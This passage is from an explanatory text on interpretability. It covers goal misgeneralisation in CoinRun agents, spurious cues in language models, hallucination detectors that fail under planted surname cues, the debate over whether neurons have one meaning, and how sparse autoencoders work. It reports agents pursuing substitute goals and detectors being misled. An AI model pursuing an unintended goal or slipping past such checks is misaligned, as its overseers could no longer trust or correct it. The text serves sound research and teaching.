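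For the test, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They expect the substitute goal to be easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often.

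An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the experiment needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report the clearest comparison in *CoinRun*. Their agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between three moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these two figures do not depend on whether it works.

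The agent may have learned a rule other than "go right". In training, going right always ended at a wall, so the rule might have been "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "go right". But the network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So one training run produced different wrong rules in two parts of the same system. Someone who interpreted only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

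An agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up keys was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

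Sometimes it is unclear which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The designers may have wanted the agent to seek lines or to seek yellow objects, and either goal would have led it to the yellow line during training.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues moved a piece of cheese around within one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite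 large. There seems to be no general figure for how much variety is enough.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models can pick up misleading cues from the form of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this in experiments at Northeastern University and MIT. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a Wikipedia-based database of facts and sorted them by relation, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording bland ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that only the pattern indicated the relation.

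The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences. They then asked it to complete the pairs using either the pattern from training or a pattern that belonged to a different subject. This comparison tests whether the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, in which case the pattern would make no difference.

| Size of model (parameters) | Training wording, usual pattern | Wording and pattern from another subject | Paraphrase, usual subject | Paraphrase, another subject |
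|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

The pattern made a large difference at every model size. The larger models did better on paraphrases about the usual subject, but the largest model did no better than the smallest when the wording came from another subject.

Changing the meaning mattered much less, as long as the result still read like a sentence. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, the largest model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time, the same as with synonyms. When they filled the pattern with random words, it gave the trained answer only 13% of the time, although Shaib and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model answers "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France".

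Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o. On a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, they replaced the words of prompts with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% when these prompts followed a familiar pattern and 36% when they followed an unfamiliar one. This is much weaker evidence, which they call speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o trained on the relevant data. The way they sorted the patterns is also a problem. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model will tend to do better on prompts close to ones it got right than on prompts close to ones it got wrong, whatever the reason for the original mistakes.

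### Surnames and confident false answers

A planted cue can also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six facts, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. The surname was the cue. With probability ρ, a fact was the one assigned to the person's surname, and otherwise it was chosen at random from all the possibilities. The control was ρ = 0, where the surname carried no information about the facts.

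The researchers trained small language models on texts about 10,000 of these people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of some of those people, and of others who weren't in the texts, whose names they had created by changing a middle name. Any answer about someone who wasn't in the texts is a hallucination, a plausible statement with no basis in fact. The researchers tested whether existing detectors could tell the two kinds of answer apart. Some detectors measure how uncertain the model is about its next word, and another is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations. Several did well at ρ = 0, but most of them failed at ρ = 0.9. The same thing happened when the researchers trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the invented people.

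Confidence becomes less useful for detecting hallucinations as surnames become better predictors of birthplace. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. At ρ = 0, the best guess about a stranger is right one time in 100, so a well-trained model spreads its probability over many cities, and its low confidence is a sign of hallucination. At ρ = 0.9, the city associated with the surname is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 90%. A model that has learned this association correctly will therefore be about 90% confident about the birthplace of someone who doesn't exist. The detector is meant to measure whether the model has learned about this particular person, but the confidence now comes mostly from the surname.

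Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks. The right answers are 1 and −1, and the size of the output counts as confidence. In one region of inputs, a cue gives the right answer 99% of the time, so the average right answer there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 when the cue indicates 1, and −0.98 when it indicates −1. Under their assumptions, a model that generalises well gives outputs close to these averages for new inputs in the region, so any confidence threshold below 0.98 accepts them. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check, because its confidence would be low on all other inputs, but it would be useless on new inputs.

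Adding training examples that answered "I don't know" to questions about unknown people did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models declined less often when asked about unknown people, and they answered fewer questions correctly about people they had been trained on. Nearly all of that lost accuracy came from declining when they should have answered. The link to surnames apparently made it harder for the models to tell known people from unknown ones. This happened in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

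Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-5 and other existing models, this time without planting anything. To get a rough measure of association, they compared the Wikipedia articles that mention the things in a question with those that mention the things in the answer. When more of these articles overlapped, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more consistently. For example, when asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which shares far fewer articles with the term "computer scientist". The trend looks like the surname effect, but the measure doesn't isolate misleading links, because things that often appear together in articles may also go together in fact.

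### Looking for cues that nobody planted

Planting a cue makes its effect easier to isolate, but doesn't show how common such cues are. The researchers chose the surnames, the sentence patterns and the position of the coin, as well as how reliable each would be in training. A model that picks up a 90% link between surname and birthplace might rarely encounter one that strong in ordinary text.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from ordinary training data instead. Its main test case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Shortcuts are a known problem with this task. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that models given only one of the two sentences could often get the right answer on popular datasets.

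UNMASK first has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". It then keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but this association doesn't show whether a model trained on the data uses the word to predict labels.

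To find out, UNMASK has a language model rewrite an example so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops clearly and consistently over many examples, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses. On Pearl's ladder, this moves the claim from association to intervention, though the intervention changes the input, not the network's activations.

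Ten patterns from MNLI reached the final list, including several kinds of word overlap between the two sentences, and negation in the second one. The test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive initial training. The only pattern that neither model measurably relied on was a first sentence with "always" or "every" followed by a second with "never" or "no". It had one of the strongest associations in the data, with odds about ten times as high, so someone who looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that the models relied on it.

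To check whether their test would confirm any pattern they gave it, the researchers ran a control on film reviews, where words of praise and complaint go with the label because the task is about them. Thirteen patterns passed the statistical checks and appeared often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. This is reassuring, but the control used a single training run of one model.

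The method can find only cues that fit in a short true-or-false program, so it misses cues such as topic or style. An edit may also change more than the cue it targets. In a check of 100 accepted edits, the correct answer stayed the same in 94. When several cues occurred together, the editor usually removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. Still, UNMASK shows that classifiers pick up misleading cues from data that nobody had tampered with, though it doesn't show how often this happens across datasets.

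### Would more data and larger models help?

It is partly true that shortcuts like these are a problem of small models and small datasets and will disappear as both grow, but people who make this common argument are treating several different changes as one.

More data helps if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer, as the random coins did, but otherwise it just gives the model more evidence for the link. Developers who know the cue can also rebalance their existing examples, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with the patterns that UNMASK had found. BERT's accuracy on sentence pairs designed to make word overlap misleading rose from about 52% to 65%, with little loss on the original task. It still got about a third of those pairs wrong.

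Increasing model size alone did not help in the two experiments that planted cues in language models. This is expected, because a larger network trained on the same examples still gets a lower loss by using the cue.

Better initial training has had more mixed results. Before any correction, RoBERTa got about 74% of the same misleading pairs right, far more than BERT. But Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to recognise toxic online comments, where the misleading cue was the mention of a group of people, such as members of a religion or ethnicity. RoBERTa's accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59% on its own worst group.

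D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in image models when they compared ResNet-50 with a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The larger model raised accuracy on very low-contrast pictures from 9% to 46%. But the accuracy of copies that differed only in the last stage of training still varied far more on these pictures than on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.1. A developer training the larger model therefore still couldn't be sure how well a particular copy would handle low-contrast pictures.

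These experiments do not establish whether the same is true of the largest current models. The largest model in which researchers planted a cue had 13 billion parameters, and Shaib and colleagues did not test models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model might detect that a question about Paris makes no sense. It could also write sensible reasoning and still take its answer from the sentence pattern, and testing only its answers would not always reveal which had happened.

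## Inspecting single neurons: how many have one meaning?

A model's answers do not always reveal the rule behind them, so researchers also look inside the model, where the smallest unit they can inspect is a single neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) explains why a neuron might be interpretable. The next layer takes the neuron's activation as an input, so the activation might represent some property that the next layer needs.

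Estimates of how often a neuron has one meaning differ widely. In 2023, a survey at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the neurons in one language model as interpretable. In October 2026, the researcher who had started that project estimated that roughly 90% of what he examined in a newer model had one main function. Models and tools improved between the two estimates, and the meaning of "interpretable" also changed.

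### How to describe a neuron

Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text or pictures, record the neuron's activation on each input, and pick out the inputs with the highest values. (They say that the neuron "fires" on these inputs.) A person or a language model then writes a short description of them, such as "mentions of the *Titanic*". To test the description, someone who has only the description predicts where the neuron will fire on new inputs. If the predictions match the real activations, the description is right at least for inputs like those.

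Automation has made it practical to describe neurons in large numbers. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write the descriptions and published one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

Researchers can also start from a property of the text and look for a neuron that tracks it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a property from the activations of only k neurons. With k = 1, the accuracy shows how well a single neuron tracks the property. If the accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the property is spread over several neurons. But a neuron that tracks French text very well may also fire on something unrelated, and this test would not necessarily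 show it.

The usual method has a similar weakness, because its result depends on how far down the list of inputs the researcher reads. Here is an invented example, with 10,000 passages ranked by how strongly they activate one neuron.

| Passages read | What they are about |
|---|---|
| Top 20 | The sinking of the *Titanic* |
| Top 200 | The *Titanic* and other sea voyages |
| Top 2,000 | All of these, plus steam engines and other inventions of the period |

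A reader who stops after 20 passages will report one meaning, while one who reads 2,000 will report two or three, unless they count "the age of steamships" as a single meaning. There is also no standard way to set the cut-off. A cut-off at the top 1% of these passages keeps 100. If the highest activation is 10 and only 15 passages exceed 5, a cut-off at half the maximum keeps 15.

The number of meanings found also depends on the tool. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system designed to look for several meanings per neuron. The system splits a neuron's responses into simple conditions, groups the conditions that are close in meaning, and treats each group as a separate meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the final refinement step listed about five meanings per neuron, where a tool built to give one short description would have listed one.

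### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Zoom In* (2020), as quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Nobody could think of a reason for a network to combine these. Superposition is a possible explanation, because a network with too few neurons could use the same one for cats and cars, which seldom appear in the same picture.

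Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL came out the same year. That model has 307,200 neurons, so the 1.7% is about 5,200 of them. Much of the field stopped trying to interpret single neurons and began to train sparse autoencoders, which are used to find meaningful directions instead.

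Nick Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI survey. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the evidence, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He went back to the familiar grid of cat and car pictures, looked for one thing they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects a V shape.

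The new description covers inputs that the old one did not. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The flames and pool tables are good evidence for the new description because neither is a cat or a car. The dobermann helps rule out "animal faces". Cat legs are harder to explain with the new description, although a pair of legs can form a V.

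That last step shows how easily one can stretch a description. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. But a determined reader can find something in common between almost any five items. Testing the description on new cases would separate a discovery from a lucky guess. A neuron for Italian products should fire for parmesan but not for Japanese motorcycles.

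Sometimes a closer check finds one meaning in a neuron that seems to have several. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the debate on his blog thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also gave "pr". In Base64, a text that begins with "pr" and another lowercase letter always begins with "cHJ", so a model that reads a lot of Base64 could learn that "cHJ" and "pr" go together.

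### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata thinks that some neurons have more than one meaning, but that these meanings are usually related, and that the relation is easiest to see by watching the neuron develop during training. One neuron he describes first fired on the letters "iy", then also on "diy", and later on "do it yourself". He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. Each step is small and makes sense given the one before, but the connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", is hard to see from the finished neuron alone.

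One of a neuron's features is a good clue to the others under recursive generalisation, but gives almost no information about them under superposition.

To find out which was happening in InceptionV1, Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and the training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99–100% were in the retrained one. Since the retrained network had no more neurons than the original, this suggests that a shortage of neurons hadn't made them hard to interpret.

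Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car. In larger versions, this neuron split into neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, the neurons in the smallest versions should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

This is an important result if it holds up, though "easily interpretable" is his own judgement of networks he trained himself. It also contradicts *Toy Models of Superposition* less directly than it may seem to, because the features in that paper's 20-feature experiment occurred independently, so there were no related ones to merge into a broader category. Natural pictures contain many related features. A network without room for every feature may merge related ones first and pack unrelated ones together only when no sensible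 mergers remain. If so, the toy model describes something that does happen but is rare in practice.

A legible version of InceptionV1 doesn't prove that the original was free of superposition either. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture, including its messy deep layers, and tracked the least legible neurons he could find during training. They too had spread to neighbouring features, but had spread too far.

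Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. The circuit appeared to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if to store it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and as far as he knows, nobody has published one. A single example was weak evidence for a theory that shaped years of research, but the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues later gave the theory independent support.

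### From 1.7% to 90%

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. The neurons in the staircase network could not go below zero, so only their positive end was worth describing. A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and up. It passes the gate through a smooth version of the cut-off at zero (SiLU, which turns a number g into g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)) and multiplies the result by up. With a gate of 2 and an up of 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. With the same gate and an up of −3, it is about −5.3. With a gate of −2, the same two values of up give only about −0.7 and 0.7. One neuron can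 therefore have large positive and large negative activations, and quite different inputs may cause each.

Counting poles with one main job gives a higher percentage than counting neurons with one. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons will still have two different jobs, one at each pole.

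Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure. It depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages do. He didn't think a single score was very important and had removed it, but early readers felt lost without one. Among the neurons he had examined more closely, again looking at strong activations, he judged that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

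Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK. The "iy" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Its history links "iy" to "do it yourself", so Cammarata can call this one job with an offshoot. But someone using the neuron's activation to infer what is in the model's input still has to choose between two possibilities. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is closer to what people had meant by "polysemantic".

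Mowshowitz warns on his blog that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison from the essay, which re-examines GPT-2 XL, the model Cammarata surveyed in 2023. With the help of current AI tools, he looked at a random sample of 500 of its neurons and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning.

| | Survey of 2023 | Second look, 2026 | Qwen audit, 2026 |
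|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What it counts | Neurons | Neurons, in a sample of 500 | Poles |
| What passes | An automatic description that scores well | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Share that passes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from the tools, the question, or both. It is too large to be chance, because the sampling error for 500 neurons is only about two percentage points, and the weights of GPT-2 XL haven't changed. In the 2023 survey, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the score depended on how closely the activations predicted from that description matched the real ones. A neuron could fail because it had no clear meaning, because the tool missed the meaning, or because the description was right about the topic but poor at predicting exact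 values. A person who asks whether a neuron has one main meaning would count the last kind as having one.

Running today's tools under the 2023 test would show how much of the increase came from better tools. Cammarata gives one example of an error clearly caused by a tool. The *Titanic* neuron in his essay seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the words before the point where the neuron fired. Often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

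### What strong activations do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, followed on 10 November. It tests predictions as well as making judgements, and it studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each piece of text.

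They began with the weak activations, which cause much of the argument over thresholds. Each time the model processed some text, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert groups to zero, so a neuron zeroed on one passage could stay active on the next. The model's loss in predicting the next piece of text rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

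This is a good reason to describe neurons mainly by their strong activations, but a weaker reason to ignore the weak ones, because the loss is an average. If the weak activations mattered for only one passage in a thousand, and removing them doubled the loss there, the average would rise by 0.1%, far too little to notice within the 2.9%. People who look for unwanted behaviour are often looking for something roughly that rare.

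For each of a neuron's strong activations, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it had affected. They grouped activations with similar connections and called each group a mode. In the Qwen model, most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had used circuits in much the same way to split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons with one meaning each.

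The advantage of sorting by connections over sorting by topic is that it doesn't depend on whether a person finds two passages similar, but it doesn't always yield one meaning per neuron. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that they aren't claiming every neuron means one thing, which is much more cautious than "already clean".

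In the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate language model, the judge, received only this description.

In the detection test, the judge had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were chosen at random. Random passages make the test easy. If a neuron fires on passages about the *Titanic*, a judge given the vague description "ships" would still do very well, because few random passages mention ships. Even a judge with 95% accuracy can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those and 5% of the rest. It will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

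The simulation test is more demanding. Deleting a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The judge guessed the neuron's activation at each point in the text, and the researchers replaced the real values with these guesses to see how much of the damage they undid. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% as much damage as a perfect simulation of this kind could. If a perfect simulation could undo 80% of the damage, for example, the guesses undid about 58%. This is still impressive, and the test is closer to the one most neurons had failed in 2023 than a count of main jobs is.

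In the synthesis test, a language model used descriptions of neurons to write new text meant to activate them. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the words and word pieces that language models read. A wrong description is unlikely to produce such text, but an incomplete one easily could. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to Colorado could write a passage with enough about Colorado to activate it more strongly than anything in the collection, without learning that it also responds to tornadoes.

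According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers will find it hard to guarantee that they understand everything a neuron does, even if they can make sense of part of it. His joking example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and labeling each neuron separately does not explain what any pair does.

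The harmful rules in the previous section would be easy to miss for the same reason. In a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, the neurons for grass and for cows could both be easy to interpret, because the mistake is in the weights that connect them. To find it, an inspector would have to follow those connections and recognise that using grass as evidence of a cow is a problem.

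Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as entries in a crossword do, so reading the whole network might be easier than hunting for one vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. Even so, in a model with a million poles, the 2–4% that nobody understands yet would come to between 20,000 and 40,000 poles.

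### A check from outside the company

Goodfire has a commercial interest in good news about interpretability. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion and that it planned to spend part of the new money on the next version of its core product. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees. One person Mowshowitz quotes noticed that the excitement there came largely from people who don't work on interpretability, while specialists, including Leo Gao, called the essay "fine". All this makes an independent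 check of the results more valuable, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

The closest work to a repeat of the Qwen audit is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November on a blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers. It examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output, which is simpler than what makes the neuron fire. The layers of a language model pass along a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron has one fixed list of its own, called its output vector, and affects the stream only by multiplying this vector by its activation and adding the result.

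One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a question about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John". Anyone who sorted its inputs by topic would call it polysemantic, even though its effect is the same in both cases. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John, because it covers only the inputs.

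Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results support the view that neurons are worth reading. They don't confirm the figure of 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted cases rather than poles and judged neurons by their outputs rather than their inputs.

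Superposition can occur even if every neuron has a single meaning. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each position in the text, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. The model's 307,200 neurons all write to this stream, so their output vectors have to overlap. Unless most of these neurons duplicate one another, the stream carries more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, but finding fewer polysemantic neurons does not refute it.

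Shone and Dunlap also tested single neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose each neuron by what made it fire and what it added. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has such examples is therefore probably better off training a classifier. The neurons needed no labels, which is useful when nobody has yet collected examples of the fault.

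## Splitting activity into features with sparse autoencoders

A direction can have a clear meaning even when no single neuron does, as in the staircase network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find such directions in a model's activations without a list of meanings to look for. It finds directions that people can label, but a good label does not guarantee that the direction matches a feature of the model. Simpler methods have also outperformed SAEs in most of the practical comparisons.

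### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is trained on a model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 500 million tokens of web text and took 2,304 activations per token from a layer near the middle. An SAE processes each token's list of activations, x, in four steps.

1. The encoder calculates one coefficient for every latent in its dictionary: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). No coefficient can be negative, and most should be zero.
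2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results, plus a constant: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.
3. The loss compares the rebuilt list x̂ with the original and adds a charge for the coefficients: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder's weights and the latents' directions to lower the loss.

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, summed over all the activations. In the second term, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could halve the penalty by halving all the coefficients and doubling the lengths of all the directions, which would leave x̂ unchanged.

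A small example shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the model has two activations and the dictionary has four latents, which point right, left, up and down. They can rebuild any activations exactly. For instance, (0.3, −0.8) is 0.3 of the right-pointing latent plus 0.8 of the downward one. Four latents turned by 45 degrees can do the same, so the first term is zero for both dictionaries and doesn't favour either. Now suppose the model stores a feature along (1, 0). When only that feature is on, the original dictionary needs one coefficient of 1, while the turned one needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The penalty therefore pulls latents towards directions that the activations often lie along.

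The sparsity penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If a feature has strength 1 and a latent points exactly along it, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1, and with λ = 2 or more the latent never fires. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues responded to side effects of this penalty with a version that calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Other versions replace the penalty. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of latents that exceed it.

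Researchers have to choose how many latents to put in the dictionary, because nobody knows how many features a model has. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents per activation dimension, a common ratio, which made 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B. Some features get no latent if the dictionary is too small, while training can use the extra latents for combinations of features if it is too large.

The latents have no names, so researchers usually label them as they do neurons, from the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model guess from each label alone which of 100 other passages the latent fired on. The share of correct guesses is the latent's interpretability score. Half of those passages were random ones on which the latent didn't fire. Including random passages makes the test easy, as it did for neurons.

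An average of such scores can overstate how interpretable a dictionary is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which most latents each fire on one particular pair of words and the few others reconstruct everything else. If 97,000 of 100,000 latents were of the first kind, the dictionary would look 97% interpretable, even though the other 3,000 would do nearly all the reconstruction. The team recommends weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

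### What it found in language models

Early work on small models, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), found latents for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. The best-known latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. OpenAI also trained SAEs on GPT-4.

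These dictionaries missed a good deal of the variation in the activations. The usual measure is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet it was at least 65%, so up to 35% of the variation was missing from the rebuilt activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU dictionary reached 85%. The latents that fire can also be hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest typing any sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled latents, and looking at which ones respond. In their experience, the latents don't perfectly fit a clear explanation.

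### Two features in one latent

The penalty can also favor a latent that wrongly merges two features. In the triangle from the section on mathematical arguments, features A, B and C share two neurons, and their arrows point 120 degrees apart. When A and B are on together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), an arrow of length 1. Latents along A and B rebuild it exactly with two coefficients of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along their sum also rebuilds it exactly, with one coefficient of 1, at a penalty of λ. If the dictionary has room for this merged latent, adding it lowers the loss.

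The encoder can easily switch between the merged latent and the separate ones. Suppose each latent computes ReLU(2r − 1), where r is the reading along its own direction. When A and B are both on, r is 1 for the merged latent and 0.5 for the separate ones, so only the merged latent fires, with a coefficient of 1. When A is on alone, r is 1 for A's latent and 0.5 for the merged one, so only A's latent fires.

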